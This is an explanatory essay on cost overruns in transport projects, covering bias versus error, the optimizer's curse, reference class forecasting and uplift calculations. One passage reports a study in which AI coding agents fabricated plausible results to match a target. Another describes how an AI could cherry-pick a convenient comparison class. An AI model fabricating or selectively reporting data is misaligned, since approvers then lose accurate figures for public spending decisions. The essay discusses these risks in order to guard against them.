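Love, Ahiaga-Dagbui and Irani (2016), in *Cost overruns in transportation infrastructure projects*, put more weight on the difficulty of the work itself. Early decisions can create hidden weaknesses that do no harm until something else goes wrong. Suppose the bypass designers rely on an old map of underground pipes. Nobody notices the problem until a digger hits a water main, and then one crew has to redo its work while another waits. Love and colleagues argue that such causes interact, so pricing each risk separately will miss part of the cost.

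Checking documents suits an AI advisor best when an estimate is low because of error. The advisor can add up the columns, find prices that are three years out of date, and notice that the drawings show four bridges while the cost plan includes only three. It should also record whether each mistake raises or lowers the estimate. If ten unrelated mistakes were each equally likely to do either, the chance that all ten would lower it would be 1 in 1,024. Such a result would deserve attention but would not prove bad faith, because the most common mistake may be to forget an item, and leaving out a cost always lowers the estimate. No reader of the documents can detect mistakes about facts that nobody has yet discovered, such as the position of the water main.

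Changes of scope raise the cost because the public body ends up buying something different. Love and colleagues, citing an audit in Western Australia, say such changes sometimes account for up to 90% of what people call overruns. If the council adds a junction and a cycle path to the bypass for £15 million, the original estimate may have been accurate for the road as first planned.

These changes happen after the business case is written, but an AI can look for signs that they are likely, such as a consultation that is still open, a junction that appears on one map and not on another, or requirements too vague to price. Once work has begun, the AI can compare successive versions of the design and separate the cost of additions from the cost of the original road.

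### The dispute over bias and error

In 2002, Flyvbjerg and two co-authors concluded from 258 transport projects that error could not explain the low estimates and that lying explained them best. He and his colleagues now give honest optimism a larger role, treating it and deception as complementary explanations. They regard human bias, whether psychological or political, as the root cause of overruns.

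Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argue, largely on statistical grounds, that honest technical mistakes don't explain the low estimates. If they did, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and forecasts would improve as data and methods did. In their data, 86% of transport projects overran. If errors were symmetrical, chance would produce that pattern less than once in a thousand times. They also found no improvement in the accuracy of cost forecasts over 70 years.

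Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking 'fake news' in a post-truth era*, attacked the 2002 paper's methods and its division of the problem into error or lie. One of their serious objections concerns the baseline. Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the budget at the decision to build, and found an average of 20% for roads. Odeck, who measured Norwegian roads from the detailed plans, found 7.9%. Love and colleagues think people who use the earlier baseline are blaming estimators for features that nobody had yet asked them to price. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that they want to know whether decision-makers had accurate information when they decided. Flyvbjerg's baseline is the relevant one for an AI advisor that comments on a business case before approval.

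Love and colleagues also repeat Osland and Strand's complaint that no evidence could count against the theory of deception, because a planner's admission of lying confirms it and a denial can be dismissed as another lie. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to infer motives from overruns alone, but it does not discredit the admissions that Wachs and others collected.

The critics also report pessimistic estimates. In *The cost performance of transportation projects*, Love, Sing and colleagues (2019) studied Hong Kong projects worth about US$14 billion and found that 47% deviated from their approved budgets. They found both overestimates and underestimates when they compared the budgets with the final contract sums. Cantarelli and colleagues list further studies in which estimators were sometimes too pessimistic. These results are a good reason not to assume that every estimate is low,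 but estimates with errors in both directions can still be optimistic on average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point to an earlier study by Love in which 55 of 58 Australian transport projects overran, even when measured from the contract.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. When the bypass gains an unplanned junction, Love's side sees a change of scope. Flyvbjerg's side asks why the planners didn't allow for changes, which are common in road projects, and calls that failure bias. Both could be true. Ika, Love and Pinto have since argued that bias and error together explain poor performance better than either alone. Cantarelli co-wrote the 2018 reply to Love, but in 2025 she, Pinto and their co-authors described the science as "far from settled".

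The statistical argument has a more basic weakness. The way governments choose projects can produce one-sided errors among completed projects even from unbiased estimates, yet the argument treats such errors as evidence of biased estimating.

### How selection makes unbiased estimates run low

Suppose ten towns each propose a bypass, and each road would actually cost £100 million. The estimators are honest and competent, and their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of £20 million. The government has money for one road and picks the one with the lowest estimate.

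On average, the lowest of ten such estimates is 1.54 standard deviations, or about £31 million, below the true cost. The winning estimate therefore averages about £69 million, and a road that costs £100 million overruns it by about 45%. The other nine estimates average about £103 million, but nobody builds those roads, so nobody finds out that their estimates were slightly too high.

The effect grows with the number of competitors, though more slowly each time:

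| Competing projects | Average lowest estimate | Overrun if the true cost is £100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 million | 0% |
| 2 | £89 million | 13% |
| 3 | £83 million | 20% |
| 5 | £77 million | 30% |
| 10 | £69 million | 45% |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. They described it for choosing the option with the highest estimated value, but it works the same way for the lowest estimated cost. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) sets out the proof, which doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. In terms of cost, the winning estimate is the lowest, so it can't be higher than the estimate for the truly cheapest project. The estimate for that project is right on average, and its true cost can't be higher than the winner's. So the winning estimate can't, on average, be higher than the winner's true cost, and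 when estimates are noisy it will usually be lower.

Ten identical roads are close to the worst case. If one project is much cheaper than the rest, it will usually win on merit and the effect will be small. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) replaced some of their simulated figures for this situation after they found a mistake in the model, but the pattern remained. The effect also shrinks when the estimates share their errors. If all ten towns use the same wrong price for asphalt, the mistake doesn't help any of them win.

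Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) applied the idea to real transport projects in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. They took 461 road and rail schemes that had competed for a place in Sweden's investment plan for 2010–2021 and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true values. They then added random, unbiased errors to produce simulated forecasts, and selected the 100 schemes with the highest forecast benefit-cost ratios. The selected schemes overran their forecast costs by about 15% on average when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and by around 30% when the standard deviation was 50%.

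Stiffer competition between schemes made the forecasting errors larger. When Eliasson and Fosgerau enlarged the pool tenfold, set the standard deviation at 40% and selected one scheme in ten, costs overran by almost 40% and the forecasts overstated benefits by almost 30%. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from 0 to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of the size those studies found.

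It is harder to say whether selection did produce the overruns. In Flyvbjerg's 2006 figures, overruns averaged 20% on road projects and 45% on railways, with standard deviations of about 30 and 38 percentage points. If the Swedish simulation is a fair guide, selection might account for most of the overrun on roads but perhaps only half of it on railways. This comparison is rough because the share of projects that governments rejected is unknown and the observed spread comes only from the ones they built. Eliasson and Fosgerau had no data on the outcomes of rejected projects either. They refute Flyvbjerg's argument that a one-sided pattern proves bias, but they accept that misrepresentation may still be common.

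Selection also requires that forecasts influence decisions. Some studies have found little sign that benefit-cost ratios influence them, but Eliasson and Fosgerau think costs almost always matter because money is scarce. Much of the selection happens before anyone writes a business case, when officials drop ideas that look expensive.

An AI advisor therefore can't detect the selection effect by reading the winning business case, which contains no faulty assumption to find. The advisor needs to know how many projects competed, how close their estimates were and how inaccurate such estimates usually are. The business case may include some of this information for the options within the project, such as the northern and southern routes. But only the approver is likely to have the estimates from all ten towns, so the approver should keep the rejected ones.

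A flat uplift solves only part of the problem. Adding 45% to all ten estimates turns the winner's £69 million into about £100 million, which gives the government a sensible budget. But their order stays the same, so the same town wins. And an AI that applied the 45% to a single losing estimate would turn a nearly accurate £103 million into about £150 million. Requiring a higher benefit-cost ratio does not help either, because Eliasson and Fosgerau show that a stricter test increases the average gap between forecast and result. But they also found that choosing by the ratio was much better than choosing at random.

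Smith and Winkler recommended adjusting each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. Suppose similar roads cost £100 million on average, and their true costs vary around that average as much as estimates vary around true costs. The estimate and the average should then get equal weight, so an estimate of £69 million becomes about £85 million and one of £103 million becomes about £102 million. Estimates corrected this way have no optimizer's curse if the assumptions behind them are right. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to find the probabilities this requires. Records of finished projects can supply some of them, which makes the remedy similar to reference class forecasting (RCF).

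### Whether a corrector needs to know the cause

An AI advisor that only has to give a better cost figure often does not need to know why estimates run low. The recorded overruns of thirty bypasses already include the effects of any optimism, deception, error, added junctions and selection. This partly answers Love and colleagues' complaint that RCF ignores how risks combine, because a finished road's final cost includes the effect of any combination that occurred. A correction based on these overruns will be about right on average if the new project resembles the old ones and competed for funds in a similar way.

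Deliberate distortion is the hardest case, and Kahneman and Flyvbjerg seem to disagree about it. According to Park, Kahneman told her in 2015 that the outside view reduces every kind of human bias, including strategic misrepresentation, as long as independent agencies carry out the check. She contrasts this with Flyvbjerg's view in 2006 that the method had low potential where political and economic motives were the main cause of inaccuracy.

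Flyvbjerg's paper is closer to Kahneman's view than this contrast suggests. Flyvbjerg accepted that RCF might also reduce strategic bias, because it works directly from the results of past projects, but he called its potential to do so low because a sponsor who gains from a wrong number doesn't want to correct it. He proposed that national auditors or independent analysts use RCF to review forecasts, that projects with inflated benefit-cost ratios be stopped or suspended, and that professional and even criminal penalties be considered for people who repeatedly mislead. Both men thus expected the method to work when independent reviewers use it, but Flyvbjerg was more doubtful that this would be enough without penalties.

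Park took the lower British overruns after 2003 as support for Kahneman. But her data don't measure motive, so they can't show whether the rule reduced deception, optimism or neither. Edinburgh fits Flyvbjerg's warning better, since the people who wanted the tram were able to argue the uplift away, whatever their motives.

The estimate being corrected also has to be independent. Suppose the bypass team knows that £100 million is an honest base estimate but submits £80 million. An independent reviewer who adds a 25% uplift arrives at £100 million, instead of the £125 million that the honest figure would have given. The reviewer can avoid this by using only the actual costs of comparable roads. If those roads cost £12.5 million a kilometre and the bypass is 10 kilometres long, the forecast is £125 million whatever the team submitted. This method is cruder because it ignores anything unusual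 about the route, but the sponsor has less influence over it.

### What each cause calls for

An AI advisor that suspects honest optimism should raise the cost estimate, because optimism makes estimates too low and past projects indicate by how much. It can show the engineers that similar groundworks took nine months and recalculate the cost on that basis, without having to persuade them that they were overconfident.

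Selection also calls for correcting the estimate, by an amount that depends on the competition the project faced. The estimate for a road that beat nine close rivals on price needs a large correction. If a failing bridge must be replaced and there is only one feasible design and no competitor for the money, the estimate needs no correction for selection. The AI should make the correction when it knows which project is likely to win and what that project competed against. It should not add the correction to an uplift taken from projects that won similar competitions, since that uplift already includes the effect of selection.

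Ordinary error is different because it may be as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it. The AI should correct the mistakes it can find, including those that make the project look too expensive. It should allow for the mistakes it can't find by widening the range around the same central figure. For example, the bypass might keep its P50 of £100 million while its P80 rises from £110 million to £125 million. If records show that undiscovered errors usually raise costs, the AI should raise the central figure too.

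When a project's scope is likely to change, the AI should ask about the change. It might ask whether the council has ruled out the eastern junction and, if not, what the road would cost with it. A general uplift would set aside money for the junction even though nobody has decided to build it, and would leave out the benefits to its users. If the council can't answer yet, the approver should see the cost of the road both with and without the junction.

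An AI advisor that sees signs of strategic misrepresentation should report them to the approver, because the people who could correct the figure may be the ones who distorted it. The advisor should describe the discrepancy without assigning a motive. For example, it could report that the survey describes a drainage problem, that the cost plan contains no money for it, and that an earlier draft included £12 million. The approver can then ask the team to explain, and can commission an independent estimate if the explanation is poor.

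## Choosing comparable projects and calculating the correction

To correct the estimate for a new road using records of finished ones, someone has to decide which roads to use, what level of certainty to aim for and which part of the estimate to correct. An invented scheme, larger than the bypass, shows how much these decisions matter. Its benefits have a present value of £340 million. The project team submits a cost of £200 million, made up of a base estimate of £170 million and £30 million of contingency, so the benefit-cost ratio (BCR) is 1.70. Suppose the department describes a road as good value if its BCR is at least 1.5. A lower BCR would not rule the scheme out, but the description can influence a minister.

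### From finished projects to an uplift

An analyst using reference class forecasting (RCF) first defines the class by writing down what makes a project comparable, for example "new rural roads in Britain costing more than £50 million", before looking at any outcomes. For projects that look too different to compare, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) suggested in *Intuitive Prediction* that forecasters predict the percentage overrun instead of the cost. A road and a tunnel have very different prices, but their planners may underestimate them by similar percentages.

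The analyst then collects an estimate and a final cost for each project. Both figures must be in the same year's prices. An AI advisor reading old reports could easily compare an estimate in 2010 prices with a final cost in 2018 prices and count eight years of inflation as overrun. The estimate must also come from the same stage of planning as the one that needs correcting, and the analyst removes contingency from every estimate.

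Next, the analyst ranks the overruns. Suppose ten finished roads had overruns of −5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 45%, 60%, 80% and 125% relative to their base estimates. The mean overrun is 40%. Five of the ten overruns are 25% or less, so the P50 uplift is 25%. Eight are 60% or less, so the P80 uplift is 60%.

The analyst next places the new road in this distribution, usually by assuming that it is as risky as the average member of the class. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2018) allows the analyst to depart from this assumption only on hard evidence, because a weaker test would allow optimism to bias the estimate again. If the road is typical, the analyst reads the uplift from the ranking. The mean uplift of 40% raises the £170 million base to £238 million and lowers the BCR to 1.43.

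Ten roads are too few for a real forecast. Their overruns vary so much that the true average overrun for such roads could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 68%, which would give a BCR from 1.79 down to 1.19. The consultants who updated the Department for Transport's figures consider 20 projects the minimum.

### How broad the class should be

Kahneman and Tversky explained the choice of reference class with the example of a publisher forecasting sales of a new novel. The publisher could compare it with all hardback novels, with books on the same topic or with the author's earlier books. There are plenty of hardback novels, but most have little in common with the new one. The author's earlier books are the closest match, but there may be only three, and the new one could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best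 compromise.

Suppose overruns have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, about the same as for the ten invented roads. The average of a narrow class of ten close matches will typically be about 13 points from the true average for such roads. The average of a broad class of 100 looser matches will typically be only 4 points from its own true average. But if the two true averages differ by 10 points, the broad class's combined error as an estimate for the new road is about 11 points (the square root of 10² + 4²), slightly better than the narrow class's 13. With 40 close matches, the narrow class's error falls to about 6 points, which makes it clearly better.

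In the Department for Transport's data, the average overrun for bridges and tunnels was 60% in Britain and 28% worldwide. The British figure came from only six projects, so the consultants recommended using the worldwide class of 117. For roads, they had 202 British projects, enough to use alone. The average overruns were similar, at 20% in Britain and 22% worldwide, but the P80 uplift was 37% for Britain and 47% worldwide. A planner who used the worldwide class for a British road would set aside an extra £10 million for every £100 million of estimated cost.

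Ireland's road agency, Transport Infrastructure Ireland, built a reference class from its own records of 40 schemes. Its *Reference Class Forecasting* guidelines use this class to correct estimates made before a planning application. The agency tested whether overruns varied with a scheme's length, value, date, contract or ground conditions, found no significant differences and kept all the schemes in one class. The resulting P50 uplift is 10%, compared with 18% for British roads, so an AI advisor that used the British figure for an Irish road would nearly double the correction.

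Tests like these are weaker evidence than they look, because a small sample can hide a real difference. In the Swiss study, Budzier and colleagues wanted a class for a planned underground store for radioactive waste, for which no close precedent existed. The median overrun depended heavily on the type of project they considered:

| Type of project | Projects with cost data | Median cost overrun |
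|---|---|---|
| Mines deeper than 300 metres | 20 | 0% |
| Other mines deeper than 100 metres | 11 | 33% |
| Stores for high-level waste | 11 | 40% |
| New nuclear power stations | 194 | 68% |
| Stores for low- and intermediate-level waste | 11 | 73% |

The researchers found no significant difference between the waste stores and the power stations, so they combined the two into a class of 216 projects, 90% of which are power stations. The same test showed no significant difference between either type of waste store and the shallower mines. The researchers excluded mines because all the mines together differed significantly from all the nuclear projects, but most of those nuclear projects are power stations. Excluding mines is reasonable, since a waste store has to meet nuclear safety rules. But a store deep underground also has much in common with a deep mine, and a class of deep mines would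 have given a P50 uplift of zero.

Some technologies, such as commercial fusion power plants, have no close match among completed projects, so planners have to use other kinds of project for comparison. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how Britain's STEP fusion programme combines nuclear fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and major transport projects into one comparison class. Planners can use such a class to see that novel, complex projects tend to overrun, but the exact overrun percentage depends on how many projects of each type they include.

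### Comparators that an AI finds, invents or prefers

An AI advisor can search thousands of completion reports for roads with similar length, terrain and contracts, which would take an analyst weeks. It can also use several reference classes. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt instructing a model to think of several reference classes before considering the details of a question, estimate a probability from each, and combine the estimates according to how informative each class is. For a road, the advisor could report the uplifts from British roads, all roads and roads on similar ground, so that the approver sees how much the uplift depends on the choice of class.

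Much of the best data is unavailable, however. The Department for Transport published summary percentages and distribution curves, but the underlying project records are confidential, and even its peer reviewers, De Reyck and colleagues, could not replicate the analysis. An AI without access to such records can quote the published uplift for roads, but it cannot build a narrower class of comparable projects. If someone asks it for 20 comparable bypasses with their overruns, it may find six and make up the rest.

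Experiments suggest that AI agents told which result to aim for may fabricate results to match it. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two agents, Claude Code and Codex, with prompts that encouraged them to try "alternative defensible approaches" and choose the result closest to the published one. Their overall accuracy held steady or improved. But where both had correctly concluded that an analysis could not be completed, the prompts led them to fabricate plausible results, using numbers from the published paper to fill the gaps. A project manager who asks an AI for "comparable roads that support a 15% uplift" is giving it a similar instruction. An approver should therefore insist on a traceable source for each project's estimate and final cost, and exclude any project without one.

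An AI can also mislead by picking a convenient set of real projects. Suppose it can choose between five equally defensible classes of 20 roads, each with a true average overrun of 40% and a standard deviation of 40 points. The recorded averages will differ by chance, and the lowest of the five will be about 30% on average. Using that figure gives the invented road a BCR of 1.54 instead of 1.43, which takes it past the threshold even though all the data are real. Real classes would share some projects, so the effect would usually be smaller.

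*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) warns that a researcher's stated expectation, or a request for supportive evidence, may shape an agent's results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) argues that asking the agent to be careful is not enough, because its caution offers no statistical guarantee against selective reporting. The paper proposes rerunning the agent on random parts of the data to estimate how often it selects an analysis because the result looks favourable. An approver could do something similar with a database of roads. A simpler precaution is to hide the final costs until the AI has chosen the comparable projects from descriptions alone, and to keep a list of the projects it rejected.

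Official tables can also rely on projects of a surprisingly different kind. *Optimism Bias and Contingency at Homes England* (Bartlett, Budzier and colleagues, 2024), which provides uplifts for the government's housing agency, gives a P80 uplift of 84% for surveys, external works and simple decontamination of land. That figure is taken from 149 sets of temporary works on railways. These may have been the best match available, but an AI that quotes the 84% for a housing site should say that it comes from railway works.

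### The mean for value, a percentile for the budget

The Swiss study shows how steeply the uplift rises with the certainty a funder wants. Its P50 uplift is 67%, for a total of about CHF 14 billion, and its P80 uplift is 202%, for about CHF 25 billion. These totals imply a base estimate of roughly CHF 8.3 billion, which gives the approximate totals for the other levels:

| Chance of staying within budget | Uplift | Approximate total |
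|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | CHF 10 billion |
| 40% | 41% | CHF 12 billion |
| 50% | 67% | CHF 14 billion |
| 60% | 98% | CHF 16 billion |
| 70% | 165% | CHF 22 billion |
| 80% | 202% | CHF 25 billion |
| 90% | 281% | CHF 32 billion |

The official estimate at the time was CHF 12 billion, which on these figures had only a slightly better than 40% chance of being enough. Swiss nuclear operators pay for the store through state-controlled funds, and the true cost will emerge only decades after the last power station has closed. By then the operators may no longer exist in a form that can pay more, and the public would have to cover any shortfall. This is a good reason to want more certainty than P50. (The Swiss foundation that commissioned the study had already called for a larger safety surcharge, so it had an interest in the answer.)

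Cost-benefit analysis should use the mean cost overrun, because a government that builds many projects also pays for the ones that go far over budget. Among the 5,303 computer projects in the Department for Transport's data, the median overrun was zero and the mean was 42%. An analyst who used the median (the P50) would add nothing to the estimate and so leave out the cost of those large overruns. If the government started 100 such projects estimated at £10 million each, it should expect to pay about £1.42 billion rather than the estimated £1 billion.

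A budget, by contrast, has to cover one particular project, and the funder must decide how much risk of running out of money is acceptable. The Irish guidelines therefore use the mean to judge whether a road is worth building and suggest P80 to P90 for judging whether the state can afford it. For Britain's High Speed 2 railway, decision-makers asked for 95% certainty that the budget would be enough.

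Using the wrong figure can change the conclusion about the invented road. The economic appraisal should use the mean, which gives a BCR of 1.43. The P50 uplift of 25% gives a cost of £212.5 million and a BCR of 1.60, while the P80 uplift of 60% gives a cost of £272 million and a BCR of 1.25. The P80 is still useful in the appraisal for testing what happens if costs turn out high.

Percentiles also do not add up across projects. Suppose a department builds 25 unrelated roads at £100 million each, with a mean overrun of 22% and a standard deviation of 30 points. Holding the P80 uplift of 47% for every road would require £1,175 million. But some roads will cost less than expected and offset others, so a shared reserve of about £676 million would give the same 80% certainty for the whole programme. If a rise in asphalt prices raised costs on all the roads, the department would need a larger reserve.

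The means in the Department for Transport's data and at Homes England are *trimmed means*, which leave out the lowest and highest 5% of outcomes. The consultants recommended this because a few extreme overruns would otherwise produce very large uplifts. But governments have to pay for extreme overruns too. In Park's sample of 39 British transport projects, one project accounted for most of the average overrun, and trimming would remove that project. An AI advisor that uses a trimmed mean should label it as trimmed and show the untrimmed figure if it has one.

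A funder can also use the same distribution to estimate how likely an existing contingency is to be enough. In an example from Bartlett and colleagues, a £100 million project with a 10% contingency has only a 35% chance of staying within budget. A P50 budget would need a 25% contingency. If the funders have only £110 million, they can reduce the scope or knowingly accept a 65% chance of an overrun. On the invented road, the £30 million contingency is about 18% of the base, and only three of the ten comparable roads stayed within that percentage.

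### Applying the uplift to the right base

An AI advisor should apply the 40% uplift to the £170 million estimate without contingency, which gives £238 million. Overruns in the reference class were measured from estimates without contingency, so the uplift already covers everything the team's £30 million contingency was meant to pay for. If the advisor applies the uplift to the submitted cost of £200 million instead, it counts the same risks twice. The result is £280 million and a BCR of 1.21, which overstates the cost by the £30 million contingency and a further £12 million for uplifting it, or £42 million in total.

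The error can be much larger when the uplift is high. Applying the Swiss P80 uplift to the official CHF 12 billion, which already included allowances for risk, would give about CHF 36 billion instead of CHF 25 billion.

However, removing contingency is not always right. The Department for Transport's small later-stage uplifts, for example, are added to estimates that already include a risk allowance. The department's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* says that a project still needs some top-down uplift even when its team has identified the risks well. An analyst who removed the allowance and then applied only the small uplift would underestimate the cost. The uplift has to be applied to the same kind of estimate that was used to measure overruns in the reference class.

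The AI needs to know how much contingency the submitted cost already includes. Some contingency has its own line in the cost plan, but some is hidden in other prices, as when an estimator adds 5% to the price of each tonne of asphalt to be safe. If the business case gives only a total, the AI can show the result with and without an assumed contingency, but it should not present either result as the corrected cost.

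An uplift cannot correct an estimate that was made for a different project. If the council adds a junction after the team has priced the road, the department's rules require new base costs, and the analyst then adjusts these new costs for risk or optimism.

### How much weight to give the team's forecast

The class average ignores what the team knows about its own road. The team may have a good ground survey or an unusually simple route, and an estimate that disregarded this would waste information. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to use both. Their procedure has five steps: choose a class, establish its distribution, get the expert's own forecast, assess how well such forecasts predict outcomes, and move the forecast towards the class average accordingly. The last step uses this formula:

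**corrected forecast = class mean + *r* × (team's forecast − class mean)**

Here *r* measures how well such forecasts have predicted outcomes, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of a publisher whose impressions of manuscripts are unrelated to later sales. The publisher should forecast average sales for every book. If the impressions had always been right, the publisher could trust them completely.

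The team on the invented road expects to overrun its base estimate by 10%, and so to spend £17 million of the £30 million contingency. The class mean overrun is 40%. If *r* is 0.3, the corrected overrun is 40 + 0.3 × (10 − 40), or 31%. The cost is then about £223 million and the BCR is 1.53, so the road passes the threshold it failed when its BCR was 1.43.

| Calculation | Cost | BCR |
|---|---|---|
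| Submitted estimate | £200 million | 1.70 |
| 40% uplift on the submitted estimate | £280 million | 1.21 |
| 40% uplift on the base estimate | £238 million | 1.43 |
| 31% uplift on the base estimate, after partial correction | £223 million | 1.53 |

The verdict depends on *r*, which the department may not know. The BCR reaches 1.5 when the overrun is 33.3%, which requires an *r* of about 0.22. The road narrowly fails if *r* is 0.2 and narrowly passes if it is 0.25. A small change in the team's forecast could also affect the verdict. If the AI treated the whole £30 million contingency as the team's forecast, the corrected overrun would be about 33.3% and the BCR almost exactly 1.50.

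To calculate *r*, a department needs records of earlier forecasts and their outcomes. Without them, it has to rely on judgement, and a project's sponsor has an incentive to argue for a high value. Edinburgh's tram planners similarly argued for a lower uplift by claiming they had the risks under control. An AI advisor should calculate *r* from records where it can, and otherwise show the result for several values of *r*.

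The formula also has a weakness when a whole profession is optimistic. It treats the team's 10% as a sign that this road is safer than average. But if every team forecasts about 10% and the average result is 40%, this team's forecast says nothing special about its road. Applying the formula to all of them would produce an average forecast of 31%, still 9 points too low. The remedy is to compare the team's forecast with those of earlier teams. If they also forecast 10% on average, the corrected overrun is the full 40% and the BCR is 1.43. If they forecast 20% on average, this team really is more confident than most, and the corrected overrun is 37%. (In this version the multiplier equals *r* only if forecasts vary as much as outcomes do.)

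On this reasoning, 1.53 is right only if earlier teams' forecasts were centred on the true average. British transport records suggest that they usually weren't, so an AI should not use the simpler formula without checking this. Kahneman and Tversky presented their procedure as a suggestion for improving practice, and said that nobody had yet systematically evaluated it.

The team's information can also point to a higher cost than the class does. In one of the Irish agency's worked examples, a road with a base estimate of €48.0 million has two significant bridges and stretches of extremely poor ground. The class gives a P50 forecast of €51.6 million, while the team's risk analysis gives €59.5 million. The guidelines suggest that the higher figure may be right, because this road is riskier than the typical project in the class. An AI programmed only to look for optimism might have ignored the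 team's higher estimate.

### When several reviewers correct the same estimate

A business case may pass through the sponsor's AI, the department's and the Treasury's. If each one adds an uplift to the total it receives, the corrections compound. For the invented road, the sponsor adds £30 million of contingency to reach £200 million. The department's AI adds 40%, raising the total to £280 million, and the Treasury's adds another 40%, raising it to £392 million. The BCR falls to 0.87, so a road that probably returns £1.43 for every £1 spent appears to return less than it costs.

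Two reviewers who use the same class of comparable projects are relying on the same evidence, so the second should check the first reviewer's calculation and leave the uplift alone if it is right. If they have used different classes and found overruns of 40% and 30%, a sensible combined figure is somewhere between the two, rather than the 82% they would get by applying one on top of the other.

To avoid counting the same risk twice, every version of the business case should keep the base estimate separate and list each allowance with its amount, its source and the risks it covers. The list should also show any correction for the way the project was selected. A later reviewer can then replace an allowance instead of adding to it.

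A reviewer who always chooses the more cautious of two cost estimates can replace optimism with pessimism. Suppose a risk analysis and a class forecast are both right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of £20 million. The higher of the two will be about £11 million too high on average. Both worked examples in the Irish guidelines end with the higher figure, though there is a reason for each choice.

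Estimates at an Australian state road authority seem to have been too cautious. In *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010) describe how its estimators added a contingency within ranges based on past projects, then checked the result against historical records. Final costs averaged 9.7% below the estimates, and three-quarters of the projects did not go over budget. The study does not show that the two steps counted the same risks twice. Liu and colleagues warn that persistent underspending ties up money that could have paid for other projects.

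Liu and colleagues preferred this method to a conventional contingency mainly because it avoided overruns. In their figures, however, the conventionally estimated projects came closer to their estimates on average, with final costs 3.9% higher. This comparison is rough because those projects were of different types and the data came from a survey of project managers.

### Correcting the benefits

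The same procedure works for benefits, but there are far fewer records. In his 2004 guidance for transport projects, Flyvbjerg set no reductions for benefits because he lacked the data. The 2020 update has some, though often for only a small share of the projects with cost data:

| Project type | Projects with cost data | Projects with benefit data | British projects with benefit data | Average benefit shortfall, all countries |
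|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 355 | 132 | 14 | 25% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 53 | 7 | 13% |
| Buildings | 149 | 21 | 17 | 4% |
| Computer projects | 5,303 | 211 | 16 | 21% |

Roads are the exception, with 219 British projects. The update also gives benefit figures only for the full business case, so an analyst correcting an earlier forecast has to use the figures from that later stage.

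If the invented road's benefits fell by 5%, in line with the worldwide shortfall in road traffic, they would be worth £323 million. With the partially corrected cost of £223 million, the BCR would drop from 1.53 to 1.45. With the British average shortfall of 1%, it would be 1.51, so the choice between the worldwide and British classes decides whether the road passes. The consultants recommended the British class because British roads differed significantly from the rest.

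However, traffic is an imperfect proxy for benefits. A bypass is valuable because the old route is congested. If traffic is 5% lower than forecast, the old route would have been less congested even without the bypass, so the time saved may fall by more than 5%. An AI should present a correction based on traffic counts as an assumption about the project's value rather than a measurement of it.

Some studies, such as the Department for Transport's evaluation of local schemes, report how far the whole BCR fell. That fall already includes the effect of any cost overrun, so an analyst who applied it to the invented road's BCR after raising the cost would correct for the overrun twice.

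When there are too few records to calculate a shortfall, an analyst can calculate a *switching value*, the value one figure would have to reach to reverse the conclusion. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a project's initial investment of £2 million could rise to £2.58 million before the costs exceeded the benefits. On the invented road, at a cost of £223 million, the benefits would need to fall by only about 2% for the BCR to drop below 1.5, but by about a third for the costs to exceed the benefits. Without any data on past benefits, an AI can therefore tell the approver that the road is probably worth more than it costs, but that a small shortfall in benefits would bring its BCR below 1.5.

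### The 54% benefit reduction for digital projects

An official-looking percentage can still be wrong. The Government Digital Service's *Digital and Data Benefits Framework* (2026) has an annex on optimism bias, which advises British government teams without good data on past projects to start by cutting benefits by 54% and raising costs by 200%. As under the Treasury's rules, teams then reduce both percentages for each cause of risk they have dealt with, here by scoring their own success from 0 to 1. If poor contractors accounted for 20% of the risk and the team scored 0.8 for dealing with them, the starting percentages would fall by 16%.

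In the annex's example, the adjustments shrink to 7% for benefits and 28.6% for costs. For a hypothetical digital project with benefits of £100 million and costs of £50 million, the BCR would be 0.31 with the starting percentages and 1.45 with the final ones. The result depends almost entirely on how the team scores its own risk management.

The 54% appears to be a labelling error. In the original HM Treasury guidance, which the annex cites, 54% is the upper adjustment for the duration of equipment and development projects, and the table has no column for benefits. The figure is the percentage by which work on the Faslane shiplift ran late, so teams following the annex would seem to be using a measure of delay to reduce the benefits of government software.

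An AI advisor that follows the annex exactly will repeat the error and cite an official document for it. It can find the mistake by tracing the figure to its source, and the Department for Transport's data offer a better starting point. In the 211 computer projects with benefit data, benefits fell short by 21% on average, though the median shortfall was zero and the worst fifth fell short by at least 85%. Based on these data, the annex's 54% is too high for an average project, and the 7% in its example is probably too low.

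## Testing an AI advisor for its own bias

A biased AI advisor can push every estimate in a department in the same direction, whereas a biased engineer might distort the estimate for only one road. If the advisor's cost forecasts for 50 roads, each with a base estimate of £100 million, are too low by an average of 10% of that estimate, the department will be £500 million short. Comparing the advisor's reports with each other would not reveal the error, because they would all share it.

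Researchers have tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for such bias, but mostly on puzzles, software tasks, salaries and short invented stories rather than business cases. The results vary with the model and the question, so a department has to test the system it plans to use.

### A score that cannot show optimism

The study that seems closest to the problem is *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026). Its 60 short scenarios include a clothing shop that is thinking of selling online and a student preparing for an exam. The researchers asked 16 models for the probability that each venture would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100. The score is the amount by which they don't:

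**score = P(success) + P(failure) − 100**

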